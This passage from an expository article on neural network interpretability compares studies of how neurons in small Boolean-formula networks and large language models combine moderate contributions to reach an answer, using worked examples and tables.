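In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found much more overlap on almost the same kind of formula. Their first example is an OR of eight two-variable ANDs, using each of 16 variables once. They trained a network with 16 hidden neurons and one output on 30,000 random inputs, each with two to six true variables.

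There were enough neurons to give each AND its own, with eight to spare. Instead, training spread each AND over several neurons, which Adler and colleagues call its code:

| AND | Neurons in its code |
|---|---|
| x₃ AND x₁₁ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x₉ AND x₁₃ | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x₅ AND x₁₂ | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

Each neuron in a code computes roughly ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − b), where b is positive, so its output is largest when both variables are true. Adler and colleagues call this feature channel coding.

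The same neuron belongs to several codes. Neuron 4 responds to four of the eight ANDs, including (x₃ AND x₁₁) and (x₀ AND x₄). It therefore also responds when only x₃ and x₄ are true, although the formula is then false. Neuron 0 also responds to this input. But when x₃ and x₁₁ are both true, all six neurons in their code respond, so the number of active neurons distinguishes a real match from a false one.

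Adler and colleagues describe the last layer as an OR of the ANDs, which is correct for the formula. In the trained network, the layer has to add up evidence from several neurons to tell whether even one AND is true, because a single neuron like neuron 4 also responds to false matches and so can't determine the answer on its own. The overlap is necessary here because the neurons are polysemantic.

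### Neurons that argue against the answer

Some neurons in this network have negative output weights, and they correct false matches. Adler and colleagues call these neurons negative witnesses, and call those with positive output weights positive witnesses. Neuron 3 has positive incoming weights for x₃ and x₄, so it responds when both are true and lowers the score. Its weights for x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs and largely cancel.

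With four variables per AND, a typical negative witness has incoming weights of about −1, −1, −1 and 2, and a bias of 1. If all four variables are true, its sum is 1 − 3 + 2 = 0, so it does not activate. If only one of the first three is false, its sum is 1, and it lowers the score of an input that nearly satisfies the AND.

About half the neurons were positive witnesses when half the training examples were true, and very few were negative witnesses when 90% were true. The 2-SAT transformer was also trained on balanced data, yet all its important neurons push towards SAT. It may not need a separate group of negative neurons, because attention already lowers the SAT logit on every formula and false clauses lower each neuron's sum before ReLU.

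Training can also switch which layer computes the ORs and which computes the ANDs. Adler and colleagues trained a network on an AND of ORs and found that most hidden neurons became negative witnesses, which detect when both variables of an OR are false. They had expected these neurons to compute the ORs. The network learned to output false if any OR was false, which is the same formula written as the negation of an OR of ANDs.

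### When space runs out

In a larger set of experiments, Adler and colleagues varied the number of ANDs from 2 to 64, with 32 input variables, four variables per AND, and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. For each AND, they counted the positive witnesses whose incoming weights were positive for all four variables.

The number of positive weights limits how many such neurons each AND can have. In a layer of j neurons, about j/2 are positive witnesses. If half of each one's 32 incoming weights are positive, they have 8j positive weights in total. Each AND uses four of these weights per neuron, so k ANDs can have about 2j/k neurons each, ignoring weights that several ANDs share. If the signs were random, a positive witness would have all four weights positive with probability 1/16, which gives about j/32 neurons per AND.

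| Hidden neurons | ANDs | Expected by chance | Found after training | Room for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 32 |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | about 2 | 2 |

When there were few ANDs, training produced far more overlap than chance would, though less than the layer could hold. The codes shrank as the number of ANDs rose, and at all three layer sizes, errors began to accumulate when the average fell below about 1.5 to 2 neurons per AND.

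The 2-SAT transformer's published lists average 1.8 neurons per assignment, but this similarity is probably a coincidence. Its lists depend on average activations instead of the signs of weights, and it had 477 unused neurons, so a shortage of neurons can't explain its limited overlap.

Adler and colleagues repeated the analysis on a vision-like task, finding four consecutive ones in a 128-bit string. The network had 128 hidden neurons and was right on 99% of test inputs. On average, each possible position had a code of 12.8 neurons, and two codes shared 2.4. A simple rule that used only these codes, ignoring the negative witnesses, detected whether a run was present with over 92% accuracy. It also found the exact positions of all the runs in 83% of inputs, although the network had only learned to answer yes or no.

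### Why training might prefer overlap

Adler and colleagues suggest that overlapping solutions are common because there are more of them than solutions without overlap. In the first example, there are about 519 million ways to give eight ANDs one neuron each out of 16, and about 10²⁶ ways if each AND can use any four neurons. Many of those choices would overlap too much to work, but if even a tiny fraction worked, gradient descent would be far more likely to end up near one of them than near a solution without overlap. Adler and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that still needs evidence.

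Their record of one training setup gives this explanation some support. With 32 neurons and four ANDs, the positive codes mostly formed during the first pass through the data and stopped growing after the second, when the error was still high. The remaining improvement came later, as the negative witnesses changed. The network therefore learned overlapping detectors quickly and took longer to learn the corrections.

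It is less clear why Bronstein and colleagues found compact networks. Their convex networks don't have negative witnesses to cancel false matches, which makes it harder for one neuron to serve several ANDs. Their theory also describes where networks end up after very long training, and a network trained for much less time can still have overlapping neurons. Their training inputs were different too. Changing one of these conditions at a time could show which matters.

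### Every neuron contributes to every output

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) describes an even denser solution. The network receives 100 inputs, exactly three of which are true, and has to compute the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs. It has 1,000 hidden neurons and a separate weighted sum for each output.

Each of a neuron's incoming weights took one of two values, in a seemingly random pattern. Typically, about three quarters of the weights were 0.1 and the rest were −0.25. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, one for each combination of weights. The table shows each group's activations with a bias of 0.05, ignoring the other inputs.

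| Two inputs | Both weights 0.1 (A) | 0.1 and −0.25 (B) | −0.25 and 0.1 (C) | Both weights −0.25 (D) | 4 × (A − B − C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, false | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| false, true | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| true, false | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| true, true | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND of the two inputs. For every pair, each neuron belongs to one of the four groups, so every neuron contributes to every output. The other 98 inputs add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over many neurons in each group. Newgas estimates that the variance of an output falls in proportion to the number of neurons, but notes that the calculation relies on approximations.

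The network didn't switch to separate detectors even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each AND its own. It used this dense solution only when few inputs were true at once. When Newgas froze the incoming weights at random values and trained only the output weights, they formed a similar pattern. Random neurons already work as partial detectors, which supports the idea that such detectors are easy to find.

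Newgas also argues that weight decay favours spreading work across neurons. The tie derived above doesn't predict this for a single output, but sharing a neuron can reduce the weight-decay penalty when there are several outputs. If two outputs each need the same neuron with strength 1, using two separate neurons gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. One neuron with an output weight for each gives √2, or about 1.4, because the penalty depends on the length of the pair of output weights, which is less than their sum. The 2-SAT transformer doesn't get this reduction because it effectively has one output, as its SAT and UNSAT logits are negatives of each other.

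### What would settle it for the 2-SAT transformer

Palumbo and colleagues suggest that neurons overlap because moderate activations have to add up. But the overlap could equally be what keeps the activations moderate. If two neurons contribute to the same decision, each needs only a moderate activation, so training would do little to strengthen either. Measuring the activations of a trained network can't show which came first.

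It could narrow down the cause, though, because the three explanations predict different relationships between overlapping neurons:

| Explanation | Expected activations of two overlapping neurons |
|---|---|
| The penalty tolerates copies | in the same ratio on every formula |
| Averaging reduces errors | similar on most formulas, with unrelated errors |
| Partial detectors cover for each other | strong on different, predictable kinds of formula |

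The last two could be hard to tell apart, because an error that looks random may depend on a combination of clauses that nobody has checked.

A stronger test would be to retrain the network at several levels of weight decay, with several sets of starting weights at each level, and compare overlap at the same accuracy. If overlap hardly changed without weight decay, weight decay would be an unlikely cause. Varying the width would show whether extra neurons become copies, as in the image classifiers, or go unused, as most of the original 512 did. Saving the network at intervals during training would show whether neurons overlap early and then specialise, or start out specialised and later spread to other assignments.

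## Do neurons in large language models combine in the same way?

In large language models, neurons' contributions mostly add up, with many neurons each contributing a moderate amount. Researchers have traced how these models predict words, compare years, do arithmetic and make verbs agree with their subjects. In each case, several neurons, and often hundreds, contributed to a typical answer. There are exceptions, including a neuron in one of Meta's Llama models that could change the answer to most of the questions in a test. The sum is also more complicated than in the 2-SAT network, because a language model chooses among thousands of tokens and some neurons lower the right answer's score.

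### A layer's first choice is rarely any neuron's first choice

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) studied a language model with 16 layers of 4,096 ReLU neurons each. It wrote each layer's output as a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by one neuron's activation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this formula. In the 2020 model, each neuron has a separate output coefficient for each of about 270,000 tokens. Geva and colleagues treated the token with the largest coefficient as the neuron's prediction, and the token with the largest coefficient in the sum as the layer's prediction.

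They ran the model on 4,000 random pieces of text. Typically, 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer were active. Each layer's prediction matched none of its neurons' predictions in at least about 68% of cases.

An invented example with two neurons and three possible words shows how this can happen.

| | cat | dog | fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron's contribution | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Second neuron's contribution | 0 | 4 | 5 |
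| Total | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The total is highest for "dog", even though neither neuron alone gives "dog" its highest score. This can't happen when there are only two possible answers and nothing else affects the score, because if every neuron adds more to "no" than to "yes", the total for "no" is also higher.

In the remaining cases, at most 32%, at least one neuron agreed with its layer. The share in which one neuron dominated is probably much smaller, because the comparison included all 4,096 neurons, even inactive ones, and some will agree by coincidence. In 60% of the cases of agreement, the word was a very common one such as "the" or "of", and in 43% the text so far had fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store very common patterns. But common words may also be the top prediction of many neurons, which would make coincidences more likely.

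Even a whole layer seldom replaces the top-ranked token with its own. Adding the layer's output to the total from the residual connection usually doesn't change which token ranks first. When it does, the new top token is usually a compromise that ranked first in neither the layer's output nor the earlier total.

### Comparing years in GPT-2

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a valid continuation. On average, the model assigned valid years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid ones.

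They examined the 3,072 neurons in one of the layers responsible. For each neuron, they replaced its direct contribution to the logits with the contribution it makes when the start year ends in 01. Most replacements had almost no effect. The neurons that mattered most each raised the logits of some end years and lowered those of others, but none of them computed "greater than" by itself.

A single neuron can't move the cut-off between valid and invalid end years to match the start year, because its activation only scales a fixed pattern of output coefficients. If it always raised later years more than earlier ones, it could make the model answer "99" every time, which is valid but doesn't depend on the start year. Several neurons together can move the cut-off. For example, neuron J might be active for start years from 20 onwards and add 1 to the score of every end year after 20, while neurons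 K and L do the same with thresholds of 40 and 60.

| Start year | Active neurons | Added to 00–20 | Added to 21–40 | Added to 41–60 | Added to 61–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | J | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | J, K | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 70 | J, K, L | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The years with the highest total begin at 21, 41 and 61, so the cut-off roughly follows the start year. More neurons with smaller steps would make it follow more closely. GPT-2's real neurons have messier patterns, but Hanna and colleagues also found that including more neurons made the cut-off sharper. The ten most important neurons in the layer added up to an imperfect "greater than".

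### Arithmetic from rough clues

The most detailed evidence comes from Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied how four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A classifier trained on the model's internal vectors could recover the right answer only at the last position in the prompt and from layer 16 onwards, so they focused on the neurons there.

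To find the important neurons, the researchers replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its activation on a different problem, and measured how much the probabilities of the two problems' answers changed. They then kept the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of each layer, and set the other neurons in those layers to their average activations. The model could still do the arithmetic. Each of the four operations needed its own selection of 3,200 neurons, although the selections overlapped.

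Many of these neurons responded to simple properties of the numbers, which Nikankin and colleagues call heuristics. They sorted them into five types.

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number in the problem, or the result, is in a certain range | result from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | division of the number leaves a certain remainder | first number is even |
| Pattern | certain digits match | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
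| Identical operands | both numbers are the same | 68 − 68 |
| Multi-result (division only) | the result is one of a few unrelated numbers | 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons raise the logits of suitable answers directly. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and often pass information to later layers instead.

A program matched neurons to heuristics. For each neuron, it ranked all the problems with numbers from 0 to 300 by the neuron's activation. If the neuron raised answers directly, it ranked the problems by the activation times the neuron's output coefficient for the right answer. A heuristic that covers k problems matched the neuron if at least 60% of those problems were among the neuron's top k. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one heuristic.

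The standard is easier to meet for broad heuristics than for narrow ones. "The first number is even" is true of about half of all problems, so a neuron with random activations would score about 50%. The 91% may therefore include some neurons whose labels describe them poorly.

### How the clues single out one answer

Each heuristic fits many answers, so the model has to combine several. Suppose three neurons respond to 226 − 68, and each adds 2 to the logit of every answer that fits its heuristic. This example uses invented numbers but real types of heuristic.

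| Possible answer | From 150 to 180 | From 130 to 160 | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 155 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 168 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 148 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 128 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Only 158 gets all three contributions. The first neuron alone would give the same boost to 31 numbers, however strongly active it was. This is closer to an AND than to an OR, since the right answer is the number that all three neurons boost. These neurons may also overlap less than the redundant ones in the 2-SAT network, because each supplies information the others lack.

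Two ablation experiments support this account. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one heuristic to zero. On problems to which the heuristic applied, accuracy fell from 95% to about 66% on average. The drop on other problems was usually smaller. If every heuristic were essential, accuracy should have fallen much further, so other neurons must often make up for a missing one. The drop was also limited partly because some neurons don't respond to every problem their label covers, so removing them doesn't affect the rest.

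In the second experiment, they removed a different set of neurons for each problem, choosing those that matched any heuristic relevant to it. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of neurons with irrelevant heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer, or about 450 over 18 layers, reduced accuracy almost to zero.

The model's mistakes show why the strength of an activation matters. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer's logit. Counting the matching neurons alone would have predicted better performance on the problems the model got wrong. The difference in contribution was small, though, and they measured only the right answer's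 logit, while the model's answer depends on how far that logit is ahead of the others.

### What a sparse circuit leaves out

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that far fewer neurons can be enough for simpler tasks. One test was subject–verb agreement, in which a model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons (fewer than one in 2,000) was almost perfectly faithful and complete, averaged over four kinds of sentence.

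Sparse here means that only a few neurons need to vary with the input. Arora and colleagues tested each circuit by fixing every neuron outside it at its average activation, so those neurons could still contribute to the score. If 1,000 of them each added 0.01 to the score on every sentence, they would add 10 in total, and leaving them out of the circuit would not make it less faithful. Their constant contribution helps to set the threshold, in the sense used for the 2-SAT network.

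A sparse circuit can still work by adding up moderate contributions. For sentences like the one about secretaries, the paper lists estimates of how much each neuron affects the difference between the two verbs' logits. At the last position, the largest is 0.52, followed by 0.36 and 0.27, and the tenth is about 0.20. A few are negative. We can't add these estimates to get a total, because an earlier neuron may act through a later one, and the same effect is then counted twice. But they decline too gradually for one neuron to account for nearly all of the effect.

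Faithfulness measures how much of the average difference between the two logits the circuit reproduces. A much smaller circuit might reproduce only half of that difference and still give the right verb the higher logit every time, so the model may need far fewer than 200 neurons to choose the right verb.

Different studies also count neurons by different standards, so the next table gives only a rough idea of scale.

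| Task | Model | Neurons | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 10 | enough in one layer for a rough "greater than" |
| One arithmetic operation | Llama 3 8B | 3,200 | 200 in each of 16 layers, enough for correct answers |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama 3.1 8B | about 200 | enough to reproduce the difference in logits |
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 257 | each has an estimated effect above a cut-off |

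For agreement and capitals, Arora and colleagues also count the same neuron separately at each position in the text.

### One neuron that can switch the answer

The same paper has the best counterexample to the summing picture. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of the 257 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4.

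Changing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Five of the six groups could change the model's first choice in this way. The exception was a group of six neurons for the general idea of a state.

They then tested a single neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions of this kind, setting it to between zero and twice its normal activation. In most cases, changing this neuron's activation could by itself switch the model's first choice from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

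The neuron still isn't sufficient on its own. To switch the answer, changing its activation only has to overcome the gap between the scores for "Austin" and "Texas", which may be small compared with everything else that goes into either score. The neuron is also in layer 23 of 32, so later neurons can amplify its effect. And because the same neuron works for many states, other neurons have to supply the information that identifies Austin.

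A neuron can be an almost perfect detector without determining the answer. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99 and found a neuron that affects the output almost only when the sum ends in 1. In 99.9% of comparisons between a sum that ends in 1 and one that doesn't, the neuron's estimated effect is larger for the sum that ends in 1. Yet on sums that end in 1, it accounts for only about 2.4% of the combined logits they traced, and it doesn't determine the tens digit. In the 2-SAT network, by contrast, a neuron that reliably detects one satisfying assignment provides enough evidence to give the answer.

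### Strong and moderate activations

A neuron might determine the answer on the few inputs that activate it most and only contribute to it on the rest. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how a neuron's effect is divided between strong and moderate activations, though they studied ResNet-50, an image classifier, rather than a language model. They set each neuron to zero in turn, recorded the change in accuracy and loss on every image, and then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the neuron.

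| Images that activate the neuron most | Share of its total effect, all layers | Share in the last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| top 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

A single image in the top 0.2% matters about 7.6 times as much as an average one, but there are too few of these images to account for much of a neuron's total effect. The images between the top 10% and the top 50% account for 46% of it, more than the top 10% do. Many methods for describing neurons look only at the strongest activations and so miss most of what a neuron does.

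These figures describe one neuron over many images, so they can't show how many neurons determine the answer for a single image. A neuron with moderate activation could matter most on an image where the others are weak. The measure also counts both harmful and helpful effects.

Moderate activations can also mean something different from strong ones. One of ResNet-50's neurons responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. With a high cut-off, "true" would mean snow, and with a low one it would mean snow or dogs. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts instead of a logical rule. Their descriptions predict activations about twice as well as earlier methods. But when they replaced a neuron's real activations with predicted ones, even the best descriptions scored only 0.07 on a scale where a constant average scores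 0 and a perfect prediction 1.

Results from language models suggest the same conclusion. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* compares blocking a whole neuron with blocking it only when its activation is in the range linked to a concept. The narrower method removed the concept with less damage to other concepts, and its advantage grew as more neurons were blocked. This would be hard to explain if a neuron had the same role whenever it was active.

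### What changes with signs, thousands of answers and normalisation

In the 2-SAT network, all the evaluating neurons push towards SAT, so a strong enough contribution guarantees the answer. Neurons in language models have positive coefficients for some tokens and negative ones for others. In the Llama models, activations can also be negative because these models don't use ReLU, so the same neuron can raise a token's logit on one input and lower it on another. Even a very large contribution therefore doesn't guarantee the answer in a language model, because others might cancel it.

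Thousands of possible answers make it even harder for one neuron to force a particular one, because that answer's token has to beat all the others. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the logit of 158, 9 to that of 168 and nothing to that of 30. It puts 158 ahead of 30 by 10 but ahead of 168 by only 1. If the rest of the network puts 168 ahead of 158 by 2, the model still answers 168. To force an answer, a neuron has to add much more to one token's logit than to the logits of all its close competitors.

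The third difference is the normalisation before the unembedding. Suppose a vector is (0, 4) and the score is its first number divided by its length. One neuron adds 3 to the first number, which gives (3, 4), a length of 5 and a score of 0.6. Adding an identical second neuron gives (6, 4), a length of about 7.2 and a score of about 0.83. The first neuron raised the score by 0.6 and the second by about 0.23, so each one's effect depends on whether the other is active. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem when they estimate neurons' effects by treating the divisor as a constant for each input, but they test the finished circuits on the unmodified model.

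Diminishing returns like these can make two neurons look like an OR when their effects are simply added. But the final normalisation divides every token's logit by the same number, so in a model like Llama, which adds no constants after this step, it can't change which token has the highest logit. So we can ignore it when testing whether one neuron in the last layer determines the model's first choice, and compare ordinary sums as in the 2-SAT network, but with a separate comparison for each competing token.

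This calculation isn't enough for neurons in earlier layers, because their outputs pass through further normalisation steps, attention and other neurons. These later components may amplify the neurons' effects or compensate for their removal (self-repair).
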